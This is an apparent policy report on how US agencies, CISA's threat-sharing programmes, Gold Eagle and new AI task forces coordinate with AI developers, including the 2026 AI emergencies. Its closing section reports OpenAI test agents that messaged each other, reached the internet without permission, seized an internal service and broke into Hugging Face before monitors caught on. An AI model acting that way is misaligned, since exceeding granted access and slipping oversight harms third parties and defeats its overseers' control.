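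In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) had shrunk from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that shared indicators had fallen by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. A follow-up audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives the figures for each year.

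| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the number of indicators shared fell by only 18%, so most of those who left can't have been sharing much. In 2022 the number of participants fell by only a tenth, but the number of indicators collapsed. Nearly all of that drop came from one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators before it stopped contributing.

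The largest contributor to AIS, a government sharing system, was itself a government agency, which the inspector general did not name. It left because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS.

The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of any strategy for recruiting and keeping them. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and the auditors tried but failed to interview senior leaders about the decision. At least one major organisation found out about the programme only through its own research. CISA had also planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS, but it reorganised its offices and never launched the marketplace. Half the participants had already gone by 2021, though, before the promotion stopped, and the published accounts of the audits leave that larger loss mostly unexplained.

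The quality of the information may be part of the reason. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reported on an earlier audit, which found that AIS did not always give participants the information they needed to fix a problem. A company that receives millions of internet addresses with little explanation may reasonably decide that they aren't worth sorting through. The inspector general later asked 135 participants about AIS, and the ten who replied found it useful, but they were probably more enthusiastic than average.

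CISA agreed with the 2024 audit's recommendations and began work on a new recruitment strategy. The number of shared indicators rebounded in 2024, but mostly because one private security platform joined in March. The platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned that CISA was relying too heavily on that platform.

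AIS is a feed of internet addresses, while the JCDC involves conversations between analysts, so the JCDC may not have declined in the same way. But AIS shows that it can be hard to judge a voluntary system by its membership figure, and that such a system can depend heavily on one contributor. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a similar arrangement for AI would depend on each of them even more.

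### What changed in 2025

CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025. By June about 1,000 had resigned or gone on administrative leave, and the resignations included 14 senior leaders, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*. The administration presented the changes as a return to CISA's core mission. President Trump also had an old grievance against the agency, whose first director, Chris Krebs, had publicly rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president thinks of Krebs when he hears "CISA".

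Many of the people who left had accepted buyouts, so CISA had little control over which skills it lost. Mark Montgomery, director of the Solarium commission's successor, CSC 2.0, said people had left "randomly from different jobs".

The JCDC's support contract with the technology firm ICF expired on July 25, and the number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had required her office to approve nearly every contract in the department. A one-year extension for ICF was awaiting that approval, reportedly along with more than a thousand similar requests. The lapse therefore looks more like the result of slow approvals than of a decision to shrink the JCDC. CISA did not call the lapse a mistake, however. It said it was reviewing contracts to eliminate waste and taking steps to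 avoid any effect on operations, but would not say what those steps were.

The lapse hurt because the JCDC had only a handful of federal employees to manage its relations with more than 100 agencies. CISA could keep the last ten contractors on emergency funding, two weeks at a time, until the end of September. CyberScoop later wrote that some CISA contracts, including for work with industry, had faltered only temporarily. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of whether the JCDC had got its contractors back.

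In October 2025 CISA also began to dismantle its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which ran the councils where agencies met infrastructure companies. Sources told Cybersecurity Dive that the layoffs covered almost all of the division's 95 remaining employees. In a court filing, CISA gave a lower figure of 54 layoff notices (Friedman, 2025, *CISA defends cuts to stakeholder engagement division in court filing*). Before these layoffs, the division had already lost many of the 177 people it once had.

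### How partners reacted

In mid-2025, Cybersecurity Dive interviewed 14 representatives of the health, water, energy and telecommunications industries. One from the energy industry said they had "not heard a peep" from the JCDC in months. The industry had spent two years working with the JCDC on a plan to protect gas pipelines from foreign governments' hackers, and no longer knew the status of the nearly finished project. The project first ran into bureaucratic trouble in late 2024, so the Trump administration isn't responsible for all of the delay.

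Several representatives had lost their usual contacts at CISA. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC said that if he got a call from someone at CISA who had worked with him on past incidents, "I'll drop everything and take that call". He did not expect that kind of relationship with people he never dealt with. A water industry representative said that CISA had trained utilities to contact its regional advisers, many of whom had since left, and that information was now reaching the government late or not at all.

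Without CIPAC, other partners feared that outsiders might get hold of what they told officials in meetings about their own weaknesses. An energy representative described the doubt as "Are we sharing too much?" The oil and gas industry withheld the work of its cyber groups and cancelled its spring meeting with the government. Telephone companies froze a project with the National Security Agency on attacks by foreign states while they were still dealing with Salt Typhoon. The government announced a replacement for CIPAC in July 2026, and CISA was still setting it up in September, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. By early December there was no public sign of whether the oil and gas industry had resumed sharing.

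Some exchanges held up fairly well. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association said that sharing with the FBI "continues to be very robust", and Weiss thought information sharing overall had taken only "a minor hit". CISA and the intelligence agencies continued monthly classified briefings, which a water-sector representative considered better than the older ones. Companies seem to have given up joint projects and frank group discussions more readily than warnings about attacks in progress.

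### Was CISA effective before the cuts?

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* noted that some experts doubted CISA was effective at protecting critical infrastructure even before 2025. Some evidence supports their doubts. The DHS inspector general's 2022 audit, *Additional Progress Needed Improve Information Sharing under Cybersecurity Act 2015*, found that CISA had met the basic requirements of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 but made limited progress on the quality of its threat information. AIS lost most of its participants while CISA was still growing, and members were leaving the JCDC's channels when it had far more staff than it has had since. CISA has also never shown how much its joint plans reduced risk.

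But the cuts did not address the complaints critics had made in 2024. Those critics mostly wanted CISA to do more, by answering tips faster, hiring more technical people and defending its partners in public. Buyouts open to almost everyone were unlikely to satisfy them, though a reorganisation that moved money from policy specialists to engineers might have. The JCDC also lost contractors who had been doing the routine work of keeping partners in contact.

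The partners' accounts also suggest that they lost something useful. A health industry representative said the partnership had reached a promising "level of maturity" by the end of 2024. Others missed specific services, such as free scans for vulnerabilities and advisers who came to their exercises. Industry representatives may exaggerate because they have an interest in keeping free government services, but they probably wouldn't complain so much about losing meetings and contacts that had never been useful.

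The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, may provide better evidence. In August 2026, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked it to study CISA's workforce cuts because Congress did not know enough about them (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

### How far staffing has recovered

In March 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, signalled that the agency wanted about 300 "mission-critical hires". Markwayne Mullin, who had replaced Noem as secretary, told Congress in June that CISA probably needed about 2,800 people (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). Later that month Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs.

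By 9 September, CISA had chosen about 250 people who were still waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). If CISA had shrunk to roughly 2,200 employees, those 250 would bring it to about 2,450. That is well short of Mullin's target, which is itself about 500 below its headcount at the start of 2025. As of early December, there was no public figure for how many of the 250 had started work.

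While Andersen was planning to hire, the president's budget proposed cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 more jobs from CISA. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, doubted that experienced people would want to join after seeing how the government had treated its employees. In May CISA still had no permanent director, and it had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025.

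DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that CISA is putting its operational teams and regional offices first. That could help the water utilities that had lost their local adviser. But Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that Andersen also wants generalists who "can pivot from day to day" instead of advisers who specialise in one industry. Generalists make sense for a small agency that can't predict its next emergency, but they will take longer to build the kind of relationship Weiss described and may struggle with an unfamiliar technical subject. In October, CISA began a yearlong review of its services, so partners may not know until late 2027 which ones it will keep.

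### Companies organise themselves

In February 2026, nine large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and the power company Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a non-profit that plans for emergencies affecting several industries at once. It grew out of an older working group of banks, energy companies and telephone companies. Its leaders told Utility Dive that the government's retreat had made the need more urgent.

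The alliance is especially interested in what it calls a "polycrisis", such as a hurricane and a major cyberattack in the same region. Each industry has its own emergency plans, but these rarely account for the others. A bank can't reopen without electricity and telephone lines, and the power company needs telephone lines to coordinate repairs. The alliance wants to settle in advance who would make the important decisions, and is working with CISA to extend the agency's response playbooks across industries.

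By September the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure had grown to nearly 50 companies in communications, energy, finance, information technology, transport and water. Its listed concerns included the cyber risks from large language models and the need to make open-source code safer (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026). In November it advised chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how their companies would respond and recover (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

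Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, thought such groups could move faster than the government but said they lack its intelligence and "antitrust immunity". The lack of intelligence is probably the harder problem. A telephone company can see that someone has broken into its network, but it may take an intelligence service to learn that a foreign government ordered the attack and plans to hit the power grid next. The alliance can only ask for that information, and its chairman, Ben Flatgard, said it needed the government's help to succeed.

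Harrell's point about antitrust is partly right. The alliance's members can still exchange cyber threat indicators while the 2015 law is in force, but the law doesn't cover plans for a hurricane or a wider agreement between competitors about whose customers get service back first.

The alliance is also selective about its members, preferring companies with the resources to contribute. It plans to consult small utilities and share its advice with them, but they would not have the daily contact with larger companies that the JCDC was supposed to provide. A second cross-industry body, the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, started in April 2026, according to HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026). In May, eight telecommunications companies formed their own information-sharing centre, according to MeriTalk. Weiss warned that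 if the alliance duplicated or bypassed the existing centres, it could confuse the companies that rely on them.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have joined the alliance, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not on its September list of members. If either discovered that a new model could attack power grids, that developer would have no direct way to contact grid operators through the alliance.

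## What other channels now link AI developers and the US government?

A developer with an urgent problem could also turn to other channels. During 2026 the Trump administration created a clearinghouse for software flaws, a program for examining new models before release, and a White House task force on AI. The Commerce Department also tests models, and leading developers have agreed to warn each other about dangers. These channels developed separately, mostly outside the JCDC, and a developer may not know which to use first.

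### Executive Order 14409

Two of the channels come from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409). One clause, which led to Gold Eagle, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse would coordinate who scans which software for flaws, confirm the flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the National Security Agency and CISA.

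The other channel gives officials early access to models. Trump gave the agencies 60 days to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to do three things:

- ask whether a model still in development would be covered;
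- let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies;
- choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so they may end well before its public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer less.

This channel best fits the hypothetical weekend test. Officials could run the model themselves, see how little it costs to find flaws with it, and help pick the software makers who most need early access. But the order has no faster procedure for an urgent discovery, and it covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

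Developers can refuse to take part, and Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. But the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month, so a developer might doubt how voluntary the scheme is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. Developers that take part may also face more probing questions about their training data and safety tests.

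The agencies were supposed to finish designing the scheme by 1 August. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it works.

Neither channel is certain to last. A later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

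### One flaw's route through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle was already receiving reports when the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. It relies on VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, an online platform where people who find software flaws can work privately with the companies that must fix them. VINCE belongs to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures of such flaws since 1988.

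One of the 180 confirmed flaws from the weekend test could, for example, be in a free software library that several manufacturers have built into control systems for water treatment plants, as other companies did with Log4j.

The developer first reports the flaw, probably as part of a large batch. Accounts differ on where the batch goes. Officials told Cybersecurity Dive and other outlets that VINCE receives the reports and that anyone can submit one. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and forwards selected ones to VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes guidance in which CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", which fits the law firm's description better.

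The next step is validation, which means checking that the flaw is real. Volunteers who maintain free software have received huge numbers of AI-generated reports, some accurate and some worthless, and a check at this stage saves them from doing it themselves. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about such reports is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at getting reliable results from the models.

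When models from different developers find the same flaw, Gold Eagle's software merges the duplicate reports so that the volunteers get one message instead of several. Gold Eagle also tries to prevent duplication by coordinating who scans what. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and specialises in vulnerability disclosure, pointed out that this coordination works only for "the people inside the tent", since researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like.

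A team of engineers from industry and government then decides how urgent the flaw is, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government may know something the developer does not, for example that a foreign intelligence service has been probing water utilities. That could make this flaw more urgent than a technically worse one in a video game.

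If the flaw goes to VINCE, the coordinators contact the library's maintainers and the manufacturers, who can discuss a fix on VINCE before anyone publishes the details. The maintainers write the patch, and each manufacturer has to build it into its own product. Gold Eagle is supposed to get the information to utilities too, but in July its administrators were still building a way to distribute it without leaks. The water industry's information-sharing centre takes part and passes relevant information on to its members, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

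Finally, each utility has to install the update or find another way to protect its equipment. Gold Eagle cannot force the developer to report the flaw, the manufacturers to fix it, or the utilities to act. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch, as it did during Log4j, but such an order would not apply to a town's water utility.

As of early December 2026, no public figures showed how many reports Gold Eagle had handled or how long they took. The best available measure of the problem is from the security company Mandiant, which said in March that patches arrived on average seven days after attackers had a working exploit, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. Saving a few hours on duplicates would be useful, but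 most of the delay probably comes later, when people write, test and install the patch.

### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Moussouris thought that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size and that, without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months. A slow clearinghouse could be worse than none if people who find flaws wait for it before telling the software's makers. Lorenc expected most of those people to keep going to the makers first and to use Gold Eagle only for flaws that need national coordination.

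A database of serious unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for spies and criminals. CISA's security record is not reassuring. Luta Security noted that the agency's access keys for Amazon's cloud service were in a public code repository for six months.

Some critics dislike the choice of the Treasury, which has no history of working with the researchers and volunteers who handle software flaws. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding such flaws, which helps to explain why the department was chosen. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships instead. He also thought the private sector was already doing well. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat have launched their own schemes for coordinating the response to flaws,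 with support from companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Cisco. CISA says it wants Gold Eagle to supplement such efforts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

The government has not named the companies that take part, though Anthropic has said it would take part. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) listed other questions the launch announcement left open, including how Gold Eagle would choose software to test, how long findings would stay secret, and whether a software company could warn its own customers about them. A company would want that last question answered before it joined.

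A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the 2015 information-sharing law expire. K&L Gates advised companies not to assume, even while the law is in force, that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. The institute that houses VINCE is also a Pentagon-sponsored research centre and must fully disclose its affairs to the Pentagon.

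These problems are serious, but most of the experts who raised them still saw some value in a clearinghouse. They most favoured the last stage, where the government tells operators about a patch and what to do if they can't install it. That fits what happened with Log4j, when a patch existed within a day but organisations spent months finding out where they needed it.

Gold Eagle would help with the 4,000 flaws that the model found in the weekend test, but it has no stated role in deciding what to do about the model itself.

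### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That could be its greatest advantage in an emergency, because a warning in a JCDC channel might pass through several offices before it reached anyone who could decide for the whole government.

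The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends around 12 February 2027, and the task force's role after that is unclear. The task force also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and keeping models under control. This is a much wider brief than the JCDC's, covering the pathogen case and the escaped model as well as hacking.

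The leaders have told AI companies to report incidents promptly, and warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and the published warning carries no specific penalty.

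Developers may still worry that their reports could be used against them. Ferguson's commission was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company that reports an incident to the task force is also telling the head of an agency that might pursue it. The 2015 law's protection from lawsuits might not cover a report sent straight to Michael's office at the Pentagon. A reporting system could address this by routing reports through Homeland Security or by setting its own confidentiality terms, which lawyers will want in writing.

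Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also run a working group on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means no court could enforce it.

CISA is not among the task force's leaders. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that as of 2 November the White House had also left the agency out of its public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Operators know CISA's regional advisers, or did before the cuts, and CISA already has plans and channels for reaching operators. An intelligence director can learn quickly that a model threatens the power grid, but would still need someone to contact the power companies.

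CISA did help write the voluntary October guidance on training and testing advanced AI agents. The guidance gives developers and officials a common vocabulary, which would help in an emergency, but it is a document with no members or staff. The agencies can revise or withdraw it at any time.

### The Commerce Department and the developers' own agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models. It is part of NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Under voluntary agreements with NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI give the government access to major new models before and after release. The two sides also share test results and advice on fixing problems. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent,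 and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

A capability emergency would require that kind of quick technical exchange. But the agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public reports on the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The center cannot demand a model or stop a release. Its position also looks weaker since Executive Order 14409, in which Trump let the National Security Agency decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities and gave NIST only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department itself set up the center, so a future secretary could rename it again or close it.

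Developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

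The agreement covers dangerous abilities of any kind, which neither Gold Eagle nor the AI playbook does. After the weekend test, the developer could use it to ask rivals whether their models can do the same. Google and Microsoft would learn that their browsers and operating systems were at risk, but the makers of network equipment would not, and neither would the government, which is not a party to the agreement. Members would risk an antitrust case if they used the Forum to agree on a joint delay, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share.

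The White House proposed a more public channel in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Homeland Security would set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Cyber Director. It would circulate warnings about AI security threats among critical infrastructure companies, as existing centres do for banks or hospitals. The plan set no date or budget for the centre, which still appears to be only a proposal. Gold Eagle now does part of this work by distributing information about software flaws, but an information-sharing centre would be better suited to warning that criminals have found a way to hijack a hospital's AI assistant.

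### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

A proposal from August 2026 would make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Sectors such as energy and water normally have a council of companies, a council of government officials and a federal agency that manages relations between them. Frontier developers would get a permanent place in that system and a known office to call. Before an emergency, they could also meet the power companies and hospitals that use their models, which would address the gap left by the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure.

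One objection to a new sector for AI is that much of the industry, including cloud companies and software makers, already belongs to the information technology sector. Microsoft or Google could have to send people to two sets of meetings about the same data centres. Homeland Security could also create an industry council for frontier developers under ANCHOR-CI without a new sector.

The choice of CISA is harder to defend since the 2025 staff cuts. The agency would also need outside help to judge whether a model could design a pathogen. Some companies might fear that regulation would follow the designation, although the designation alone would not give CISA power to inspect a model or delay its release.

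The overlap seems manageable, since many companies already belong to several groups. CISA's capacity is a more serious problem. If the government made AI a sector without giving CISA more technical staff, developers would have a new council to attend, but CISA might have nobody who understood what they were reporting.

### Comparison with the JCDC

None of these bodies gives officials a new power to stop a release. They differ mainly in what information they handle and how easily the government could end them. Congress wrote the JCDC's planning office into law, while Gold Eagle, the early-access scheme and the Super Intelligence Force depend on the president.

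| Channel | Who runs it | Who takes part | What passes through it | What it can make anyone do | Is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | CISA | More than 300 companies and other organisations, plus federal agencies | Signs of attacks, software flaws, joint plans | Nothing | Planning office is in law; the partnership is CISA's choice |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Volunteers, mostly unnamed | Software flaws found with AI, and fixes | Nothing | No; rests on an executive order |
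| Early access to models | Treasury, National Security Agency and CISA | Developers that volunteer | Models with strong hacking abilities | Nothing | No; rests on an executive order |
| Super Intelligence Force | Director of national intelligence | Senior officials; developers are told to report | Incident reports, policy advice | Nothing itself, though its leaders' agencies have powers | Unclear after February 2027 |
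| October testing guidance | NIST, National Security Agency and CISA | Companies that choose to follow it | Advice; notice of incidents | Nothing | Agencies can withdraw it |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Developers with agreements, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Models and test results | Nothing | An office the department could close |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The developers | Member companies only | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | Only what members agreed to | As long as members support it |
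| AI information-sharing centre | Homeland Security, if created | Infrastructure companies | Warnings about AI security threats | Nothing planned | Proposal |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | CISA, if adopted | AI companies and officials | Advice, plans and warnings | Nothing by designation alone | Proposal |

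## What did the AI emergencies of 2026 show about coordination?

US officials and frontier developers faced four AI emergencies in 2026, the first two before Gold Eagle existed. Anthropic built a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. Unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. For each emergency, it helps to ask who knew first, whom they told, who decided what to do, and whether anyone was following a plan made in advance. There is no public sign that the JCDC coordinated the response to any of them, or that anyone used its AI playbook to do so.

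### Mythos, spring 2026

During testing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found serious security flaws in nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), so Anthropic was the first to know about them. It announced the model in early April but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to more than 40 companies and other organisations, mostly so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

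An Anthropic official said the company had also briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and NIST on what the model could do. But an agency needs access to a model to test it. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have access to Mythos, although the National Security Agency was using it and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the reason CISA lacked access is not public.

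Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, led the official response, which consisted mostly of calls and meetings. The administration reportedly held calls with the heads of large technology and security companies. CISA's acting director joined some early calls but had little influence, and an industry source told Axios the agency was "at the table, not in the game". The White House chief of staff arranged to meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

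Agencies that wanted Anthropic's Mythos model had no obvious place to request access. Some asked the White House budget office, which emailed back that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two months later, senior technology officials were still frustrated by the lack of guidance, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

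Coordination suffered partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over the Pentagon's decision to declare the company a "supply chain risk". The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, used Anthropic's Mythos anyway. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It cited computing capacity and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic had expanded the programme by June, but it is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection.

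CISA eventually got Mythos. By 6 July it was using the model to scan government code for flaws, according to three people cited in *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Nobody has published the start date, but it fell within the 11 weeks after the April report.

A body like the JCDC could plausibly have helped, mainly by changing who got to prepare. Anthropic picked the early users itself, and few of them seemed to be companies that protect industrial equipment. Anthropic could have used the JCDC's membership list, which covers most critical infrastructure sectors, to find the operators who most needed a head start, and CISA could have passed findings on to water utilities that would never run Mythos themselves. Those operators had the most to gain from extra weeks, because patching the equipment on a cargo ship or a cell tower is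 much harder than updating a laptop. Jen Easterly, by then CISA's former director, similarly wrote that the agency "could play a critical coordinating role".

It's less clear that the body would have been allowed to do the job. If the government had run it, the government's dispute with Anthropic would have affected it too. Several people declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the court case. The body also wouldn't have sped up the first warning, since Anthropic gave that voluntarily. The most likely benefit would have been a fairer choice of early users.

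### The withdrawal order, June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a voluntary scheme for early access to models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a compulsory order signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order was an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

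Export controls treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Late that Friday, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Fortune, 2026).

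The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, according to Anthropic, the order cited national security authorities. Outsiders therefore can't check how strong the evidence was, or whether officials had considered a narrower measure. The public also doesn't know whether Commerce realised that a ban on foreign users would become a ban on all users.

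The shutdown also affected defenders. Security and technology companies had been using the models to find flaws, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described their frustration at losing access without warning. Before the end of June, Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence, which ended an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

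No existing plan seems to have guided any of this. The agencies were still designing the voluntary scheme, so it could not have handled the case. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model, without issuing an export order. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* called the approach "seemingly haphazard" and reported widespread calls from the industry for more consistent rules.

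A JCDC-like body could not have stopped the order, because Commerce had the legal power to issue it without anyone's agreement. But it might have made the order better targeted. Engineers could have told officials on Friday afternoon that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. A list, prepared in advance, of companies that relied on the models for defence would have let Commerce exempt them on the first day rather than later.

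That assumes Commerce wanted advice. If officials meant to take both models offline and chose export controls as the fastest way to do it, a better-informed conversation would have changed very little. The order could also have damaged the body, because engineers at other companies would have seen a member agency shut down a competitor's main product and might have become more careful about what they told that agency.

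### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. The agent came from a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into anything.

OpenAI had seen some warning signs before the break-in. In late May, according to its August technical report, a team there noticed agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. Monitoring tools then raised two alarms.

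| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue | Unaffected |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, shut it down, add protections and restart testing | Unaffected |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Unaffected |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the break-in | Agents break in; security staff detect and stop them |
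| 16 July | Still unaware of its role | Discloses the attack publicly, having told law enforcement |
| 19 July | Staff detect suspicious activity inside the company | Still doesn't know who was responsible |
| 20 July | Staff connect the activity to the break-in and tell Hugging Face | Learns whose agents they were |
| 21 July | Announces its role publicly | Works with OpenAI on the investigation |

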